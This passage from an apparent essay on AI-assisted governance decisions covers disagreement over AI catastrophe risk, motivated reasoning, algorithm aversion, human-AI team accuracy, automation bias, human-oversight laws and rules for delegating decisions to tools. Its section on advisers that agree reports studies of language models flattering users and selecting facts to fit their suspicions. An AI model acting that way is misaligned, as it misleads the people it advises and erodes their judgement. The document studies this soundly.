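People who barely change their estimates in response to new evidence can look irrational when they are not. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the expert's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

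Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned participants started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Either view is reasonable, and eight weeks of discussion produced little new evidence to decide between them.

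An opponent's opinion is also evidence, though. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree if they know each other's conclusions and know that everyone knows them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Still, learning that many careful people disagree with you should usually change your view somewhat. Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, lowered his figure to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results. He could not honestly lower it further, and he observed that the participants had hardly deferred to one another either.

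*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of bias. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be, which a different prior about AI doesn't by itself explain. But the superforecasters' advantage in predicting others' estimates came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The sceptics had a weakness too, since their distrust of arguments for rapid change fits with their low forecasts of AI progress. Different priors could account for most of the gap between the groups, with some bias on both sides, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

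How much this matters depends on the decision. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the later project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policy. The gap between the groups matters more in deciding whether to release a particular model. If their final figures, 0.12% and 20%, were estimates of the danger from one release, anyone who thought the harm was between 4 and about 830 times the benefit would release the model on the lower estimate and withhold it on the higher one.

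### Reading a table against one's politics

Different priors can't excuse somebody who misreads a table. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives this example, with invented numbers:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 out of 128), which favours gun control. A hurried reader compares only 223 with 107 and concludes instead that gun control increases crime.

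Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave Americans a problem of this kind. When the numbers were about a skin cream, people with greater numeracy, or skill with quantitative information, did much better than others. When the same numbers were about gun control, people tended to find the answer that suited their politics, and the most numerate were the most polarised. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when the obvious answer is unwelcome. If that were right, training officials in statistics might make their disputes worse.

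The finding has not replicated well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted six failures, three mixed results and one independent replication, in Australia. The failures include *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, and the mixed results include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) records Kahan's objection that some of these studies had different designs and samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel would meet the objection about samples.

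Their participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Greater numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic Kahan used, the less numerate half showed more political bias, though that difference may be due to chance. Political identity distorts how people read data, but there is little reason to think better statistical skills make the distortion worse.

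### Distrust after an error

People can also reject a tool without any political motive. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of them bad. All participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. If a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and a colleague in 30, an official who drops the tool after its first mistake and relies on the colleague instead can expect 50% more errors.

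In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a seemingly opposite effect. People in their experiments estimated quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise their estimates after receiving advice. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing it with a stranger. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. People seem to trust an algorithm more than someone they don't know but less than themselves, and even less after they see it make a mistake.

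In AI governance, a tool that forecasts the number of new software flaws each week will often be visibly wrong, although its users can check that it is good on average. A tool that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe may go decades without an obvious error. If people react to the errors they see, they may trust the untested tool more than the tested one.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), also by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. People who could change the forecasts only slightly were about as willing as those who could change them more. People who could make adjustments also made better forecasts than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicated the effect of adjustment but found that showing people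 how the model worked made no clear difference.

Letting users adjust a forecast by at most two points limits the damage they can do, because their version can be at most two points worse than the tool's. But if an official must apply a fixed threshold of 5%, moving a forecast from 12% to 14% can't change the decision, so the tool has replaced her judgement even though she feels in control.

### Advice from language models

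Unlike a statistical model, which gives its user a number, a language model can explain itself and answer objections, and people like this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and the AI gave more facts and reasons in the chats. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. A survey of how much officials trust an AI adviser may therefore be a poor guide to whether its advice affects what they do.

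Advice can have more influence on what people say they believe. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people's moral judgements whether or not it gave reasons. It also cites growing evidence that people use advice from machines about as much as advice from humans. A review covered by the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* may help explain why studies conflict, because it distinguishes people who evaluate advice as bystanders from those who must decide whether to follow it.

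Advice that persuades people without giving reasons overcomes the resistance that the tournament's participants could not. But it would be just as persuasive if it were wrong, which is how automation bias arises.

### Advisers that agree

Language models also tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them regardless of the facts. Someone who consults a tool to correct her bias can therefore end up more biased.

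*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people received sycophantic responses about a personal conflict and others received responses closer to what most humans would say. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. Those who received sycophantic responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and trusted the AI more.

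Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as biased, so asking users which adviser is fair is a poor way to identify a fair one. Recognising flattery may not help much either, since Maier's participants rated the AI advisers as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human ones.

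An adviser can mislead someone without saying anything false, by choosing facts that fit what she already suspects. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that most serious cyberattacks now involve AI. She mentions her suspicion to an assistant and asks for recent cases, and all five that it finds involve AI. If the cases were a random sample, and each was twice as likely to involve AI if she was right, the odds would double five times and her confidence should rise to 97%. But the assistant chose cases to fit her suspicion and would have found five whether she was right or wrong, so they are not evidence either way and she should stay at 50%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports this reasoning with theory and an experiment, in which information selected to fit people's hypotheses raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

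The studies of personal conflicts and party politics don't show how an experienced regulator would respond. Colleagues who disagree with her may protect her, but her position may make things worse if her staff use the same assistant and each tells it what she thinks.

### What better design can change

Clearer presentation helps when the obstacle is the effort of interpreting results. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which British participants read a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had affected support for extremism. Among the most authoritarian participants, 64% read it correctly when it showed that support had increased, but only 31% when it showed a decrease. When they saw the same table again with percentages added, the figures were 64% and 62%. In an earlier experiment, written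 instructions for working out the percentages had reduced the bias only slightly. The groups were small. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since no control group saw the table twice without help, but adding percentages takes almost no effort.

Sycophancy also depends partly on design. A developer can make an assistant give its estimate before it learns the user's, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. About 59% of people moved towards the truth after a debate, compared with about 49% after hearing from a single AI adviser, and debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views. However, the single adviser made more people switch their answer (roughly 35% to 38%, against 24% to 28% for debate), so an agency that judged the tools by how many minds they changed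 would pick the one that moved fewer people towards the truth.

Design can reduce people's distrust of algorithms, but only moderately. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce this distrust and found an average effect size of 0.23, which is small by the usual conventions. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), several experiments have shown that people rely more on a system they know to be more accurate. That is encouraging for tools with a public track record, such as short-run forecasters, but it doesn't help tools that estimate rare catastrophes, which lack such a record.

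Facts can change minds that seem closed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that an AI presenting evidence tailored to a person's own conspiracy theory weakened their belief in it, even when they thought the AI was human. But the effect of evidence depends on how much of it someone has already heard. At a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that those who knew the subject best changed their views least. An official new to AI may therefore be easily persuaded by the first good speaker or tool she encounters, whichever view it supports.

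Other obstacles come from people's positions and loyalties, and a better interface can't remove them. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Possible reasons are habit and status, since an expert who defers to software gives her employer a reason to do without her. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though some may simply want to agree with their peers.

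An organisation can address this in a way that a software designer can't, by asking officials to write down their own estimate and the result that would change their decision before they see a tool's output. An official can still ignore that result, but her colleagues will know she had said it would change her decision.

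## Whether people decide better with a tool than either alone

Researchers have tested many pairs of a person and a tool, and on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The case for augmentation is that the tool adds accuracy and the person can catch its mistakes. If that worked reliably, the pair would do at least as well as the better of the two, and accuracy would be no reason to consider substitution. An official who writes down her own estimate before seeing the tool's output still has to decide what to do when the two differ.

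### Better than the person, worse than the tool

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. Differences are given in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

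The result depended heavily on whether people or AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people did better, but fell short of AI by 0.54 where AI did better. The result also varied by task. Combining people with AI led to a loss of 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and a gain of 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 effect sizes, though, and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no detectable difference.

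One group of researchers in the review used the same design and similar participants for several tasks, with AI that was equally accurate in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the result depended on how well that person judged when to trust it.

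These experiments mostly predate today's AI systems, and the losses may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers as the review, looked only at generative AI and found a loss again. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

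Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap gave results in the same direction. In the newer set, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

### When overruling pays

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while the person who reviews its answers is right 80% of the time. In 100 cases, the tool makes 10 mistakes. If the reviewer overrules it in 20 cases chosen at random, she will on average correct two mistakes and introduce 18, so the pair's score falls to 74%. If she overrules a share r of the cases at random, the pair's accuracy is

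0.9 − 0.8r

so the best she can do is never to overrule it.

A real reviewer overrules the tool only when she disagrees with it. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, 100 cases divide up like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of them. If she always follows her own view, the pair scores 80% and the tool has added nothing. If she overrules it in a share a of the eight cases where she is right, and a share b of the 18 where she is wrong, the pair scores

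90 + 8a − 18b

Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer disagrees with it in 26, correctly in eight and wrongly in 18. If the reviewer overrules the tool only when sure, the two together beat 90% only if the share of the eight that the reviewer overrules is more than 2.25 times the share of the 18. A reviewer who overrules the tool in six of the eight and three of the 18 raises the score to 93%. One who overrules it in six of the eight and nine of the 18 lowers the score to 87%, although both reviewers are right equally often on their own.

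The best possible score is 98%, because in two cases both are wrong. If the reviewer made all the tool's mistakes plus some of her own, the best possible score would drop to 90%, and overruling the tool could only do harm. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a formal model with one term for how much the person's and the machine's errors overlap and another for how well confidence tracks accuracy. An official who learned about a risk from the same reports the developers trained the tool on will probably share many of its errors.

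A reviewer who is as accurate as the tool can improve on it much more easily. If both are right 90% of the time, they disagree in 18 of 100 cases and each is right in nine, so any ability to tell which one is right raises the score. This is the best argument for the view in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the answer is superforecasters plus AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two are about equally accurate, which makes equal accuracy a plausible assumption for superforecasters, though less so for an agency's ordinary staff.

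An agency can combine a person's numerical estimate with a tool's without deciding which to trust. Suppose both estimate the number of cyberattacks next month, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated. If the tool's mean squared error is 1 and the person's is 2, the simple average of their estimates has a mean squared error of (1 + 2) / 4, or 0.75, so including the less accurate forecaster improves the result. If their errors correlate at more than about 0.35, however, the simple average is worse than the tool alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. If nobody may depart from the average, though, a formula settles the estimate and the person only supplies one of its inputs.

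### Conversation instead of advice

People may do better when they can question an AI system than when they only receive its answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and that a weaker model, which scored 39% alone, raised it by 16 points. People with GPT-4o were also more accurate than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

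The same method gave a very different result for 1,621 people who received one-way AI advice with explanations. They did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more from it, but were no better at solving problems without it. An agency's most experienced analyst may not, then, be its best reviewer of a tool. But the study used questions with known answers and two AI models that are now old. A model that is right 71% of the time leaves far more room for improvement than one that is right 95% of the time.

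### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is closer to the estimates officials need. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. Some could consult an AI assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts.

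Compared with the control group, errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately biased one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

It is surprising that the biased assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in a month, its answer was 471% too high, so anyone who copied it would have done badly. Perhaps both assistants gave people a rough sense of scale or made them think harder, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The experiment also doesn't compare assisted people with people who had no AI.

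A small pilot makes that comparison. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket and measured their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Who made the forecast | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
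| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | none | 0.055 |

The nine people who checked a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. This seems to be only weak evidence against asking officials to write down an estimate before they see a tool's output. These nine tended to use the AI to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it, and officials could write down an estimate without doing that. Ming also sorted people into groups afterwards, by how they had worked, so the groups may have differed in ability or attitude from the start. With only nine people in the group, the result mainly justifies running a larger experiment.

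AI did better still in a tournament that Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) describe in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. People and AI models ranked 30 live projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The best AI model's ranking correlated 0.74 with the outcome. The best of three experts with business training reached 0.45, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 people with managerial experience reached 0.19. No combination of people and AI beat the best model.

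The best model is a demanding standard, because nobody knew which model that was until the projects closed. Some models that lead on common benchmarks ranked near the bottom of the AI models. The same problem affects the meta-analyses, which compare each pair of person and tool with whichever of the two turned out to be better alone. An agency that can't tell in advance which will be better may sensibly accept a combination that is a little worse than the better one and much better than the other.

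An agency also has to consider the effect of everyone consulting the same assistant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that when many forecasters privately consult a single AI source, they could make correlated errors that averaging cannot remove. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether sharing an assistant made their groups' combined forecasts less accurate and found no consistent evidence that it did.

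### Which adjustments help

Companies have let managers overrule statistical forecasts for decades, and some have kept good records of the results. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies. Managers had adjusted about 75% of them. At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. This was a modest improvement for a lot of work, as one company held 17 meetings a month to review its forecasts.

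Large adjustments tended to help, probably because a manager who makes one risks embarrassment and so needs a good reason, such as news of a lost customer. Small adjustments mostly wasted time. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward ones were in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the rest, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) attributes this pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

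In AI governance, an adjustment is probably least trustworthy when it suits the person making it. A manager who wants to release a model, for example, would usually benefit from lowering the estimated risk. A company could demand a written reason for every such change and later compare the adjusted estimates with what happened. In a related survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Small adjustments rarely improve a forecast, but they may still be worth allowing if they overcome people's aversion to algorithms.

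At the fourth company, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a similar problem in a field study at a bakery, where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. If a lost customer costs more than an unsold loaf, the bakery should bake more loaves than the most accurate forecast of demand. Judging whether a person's override made things worse therefore requires knowing what that person was trying to achieve.

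### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the tool gave no alert. For example, an engineer who sees no warning from a misuse classifier may not look at the conversations it passed. Medicine has some of the best evidence on the benefits and dangers of deciding with a tool, because hospitals can run trials and often learn the right diagnosis.

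*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this evidence and finds clear gains in narrow detection tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two doctors, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In open-ended diagnosis, access to AI helped doctors little. In the one randomised trial that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently missed most of the benefit GPT-4 could have provided. In another trial, wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI. Doctors as a profession can therefore trust AI both too little and too much, and pushing everyone towards more scepticism would make the lack of trust worse.

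If officials stop making their own estimates, they may gradually lose the ability to notice when the tool is wrong, and their right to overrule it would then be of little use. One study in Sánchez's review compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. The share in which they found a type of growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes over the same period could have contributed.

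Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. AI made no clear difference to experienced doctors, either while they had it or afterwards.

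*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies. The evidence doesn't show that loss of skill is inevitable, but these doctors practise constantly, while someone who assesses three frontier models a year has far fewer chances to maintain a skill.

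### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on this oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

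Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The policies that demand meaningful oversight don't define it precisely, and reviewers who are free to overrule a tool may still do so in the wrong cases.

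He also objects that these policies make bad tools easier to adopt. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use an imperfect risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion about it. If judges can't reliably detect the score's errors, that condition reassures the public without protecting defendants. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who makes the final decision.

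Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. This keeps human judgement but moves much of it to an earlier stage, when people have more time and can look at many cases together.

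Some of the evidence that Green himself cites supports human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection staff use a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. Oversight can work in some settings, perhaps where staff have information that the tool lacks. Green also cites Binns, who argued in 2020 that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. That may be a reason to give people a hearing even if hearings don't raise average accuracy.

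Some overrides may also look worse than they are. A judge who detains a defendant with a low risk score may be responding to a threat against a witness, which the score doesn't cover, much as the retailer's forecasters were estimating something other than likely sales. But this can't easily explain why judges treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores, so it accounts for only part of Green's evidence.

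His own test would be very hard to pass for rare decisions. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a tool with a reviewer is right 93% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,350 decisions in each of two groups. A benefits agency makes that many decisions in days, but no company releases enough frontier models to reach that number. Simulated releases could provide more cases, though researchers would need to know the right decision in each one.

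### How experts present a tool's output

Reviewers often pass a forecast on to ministers, board members or the public, and the way they present it affects whether anyone still thinks the reviewers' judgement is needed. Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell studied this in two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they called Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts how a policy would affect housing, jobs and traffic 20 years later. The researchers drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in the journal *Organization Science*.

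Ocean's planners emphasised how detailed and sophisticated the model was and showed the public its predictions in 3D graphics. People began to treat the pictures as the future itself and saw little need for planners to interpret them. Mountain's planners used simpler charts, left out much of the detail and presented the model as one aid among several. Their audiences continued to see the future as uncertain and to rely on the planners' advice.

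The study compares only two organisations, and planners can keep their authority without deserving it. Nobody can yet check which organisation's plans were better, because the predictions run for two decades. Mountain's planners also limited the public's part in the modelling, which protected their own role but made it harder for residents to dispute its assumptions. An AI regulator could avoid that problem by publishing the full model for anyone to examine, while giving ministers a range and the main reasons it might be wrong.

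## How to set the boundary, task by task

An agency that buys a tool has to decide how much of its work the tool should do. Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms, where they could automate almost any function and had to choose how much to automate each one.

### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a person and a machine into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a different level of automation for each. For choosing an action, the levels run from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From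 level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and these levels differ mainly in whether it informs the person afterwards.

Levels 2 to 5 support human judgement as long as the person can refuse and sometimes does, and levels 7 to 10 replace it. Level 6 could do either, depending on how long the person has to veto the action.

Parasuraman and his colleagues would choose the level of automation by asking first how it affects the person, including their workload, grasp of the situation and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. They accepted high automation of gathering and analysing information when the machine is reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions in risky settings, because people who no longer make the decisions are slow to take over when the machine fails.

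When a company is deciding whether to release a model, software could run every test attack and compute the results without human help. It could then list options for the company's leaders and leave the choice to them. If they chose to release the model, software could roll it out gradually on a schedule they had approved. However, automating an early stage heavily can determine a later choice that people officially make unaided. If software alone selects which incident reports reach an official, she can choose only among the problems in those reports.

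### Mechanism and policy

Ford draws a simpler line, borrowed from a design principle in computer science, between mechanism (tools that people can use in many ways) and policy (how they should use them). *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* would let AI identify the houses, trees and roads in an aerial photograph, for example, but would not let it even suggest which neighbourhoods the police should watch more closely.

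Policy and mechanism are hard to separate in practice. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 incident reports, 20 of them serious, and a program scores each for urgency. With a low cut-off, officials read 300 reports and miss one serious case. With a high cut-off, they read 60 and miss five. Choosing the cut-off is a policy decision about whether finding four more serious cases is worth reading 240 more reports, even though sorting looks like mechanism. Officials can take back that decision by setting the cut-off themselves. They will find it harder to take back the decisions about what counts as "serious" made by whoever labelled the old reports used to train the program.

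Ford concedes that no technology is fully neutral, but his distinction still holds as a matter of degree. A workable test is whether two well-informed people could disagree about the right output without either making a factual mistake. For example, they could disagree in this way about whether a count of training operations should include failed runs, but not about the number of operations recorded in a training log.

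Ford's ban on recommendations is harder to defend. He rejects even AI that writes its policy as a readable rule book, because many rule books could meet the same goals and a trained system would pick the one that best reproduces past mistakes. He argues that people who deliberate at least make new mistakes and sometimes find better rules. That objection is weaker against a system that can draft ten different rule books and criticise each. Ford would make AI influence on policy as illegal as foreign influence, which would stop a minister from asking a chatbot for objections to her bill.

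### The expected-loss rule

Where people agree on what counts as a mistake, an agency can compare costs. Let e<sub>T</sub> be the tool's error rate, e<sub>P</sub> the person's error rate, C the cost of an error and R the cost of the person's time on one case. The tool should settle the case when

e<sub>T</sub> × C < e<sub>P</sub> × C + R

Suppose an agency sorts incident reports into urgent and routine. The tool is wrong 4% of the time, an official is wrong 3% of the time, and her time costs $10 a report. If a mistake costs $500, the expected cost per report is $20 with the tool and $25 with the official, so the tool should sort. If a mistake costs $5,000, the expected cost is $200 with the tool and $160 with the official, so she should sort. The expected costs are equal when a mistake costs $1,000. The agency could therefore let the tool sort complaints about small frauds and send every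 report that mentions a hospital to the official. If the tool were at least as accurate as the official, it should sort all the reports, however much a mistake costs.

The agency could also have her check the tool's answers. Suppose the two together were wrong 2% of the time. If a mistake costs $500, the cost would be $20, the same as for the tool alone. If a mistake costs $5,000, it would be $110, less than for either alone. But people often overrule tools in the wrong cases, so the agency would have to measure the combined error rate before relying on the 2% figure.

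The rule depends on error rates, and for many governance tasks nobody knows them. If a tool makes no mistakes in 60 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 4.9% (with 95% confidence). That is just low enough if a mistake costs $500. If a mistake costs $5,000, the error rate has to be below 3.2%. Showing that would take 93 cases without a mistake, and no company releases that many frontier models.

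Errors that occur together can do more harm than the rule implies. Suppose ten agencies watch for the same new kind of attack, and a warning from any one of them protects all ten. If each agency's staff independently miss the attack 10% of the time, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If all ten use one tool that misses it 5% of the time, they will all miss it in 5% of cases, even though each agency's detection is now more accurate. Real officials read the same bulletins and share some blind spots, so the true gap is smaller, but an agency can't see it by looking only at its own error rate.

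Irreversible harm changes C. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it. If the model does a million dollars of damage a week and the company takes two weeks to notice, the mistake costs two million dollars. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep using their copies. Three years of the same damage would cost 156 million dollars. A tool accurate enough to approve the first kind of release may be far too inaccurate to approve the second. Some losses, such as the deaths of most people, could also leave nobody able to learn from the mistake, so a good average over many decisions doesn't make the risk acceptable.

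### Delegation that changes with the evidence

An agency doesn't have to settle the question once. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a method that continually adjusts how much weight an organisation gives to an AI system's recommendation:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

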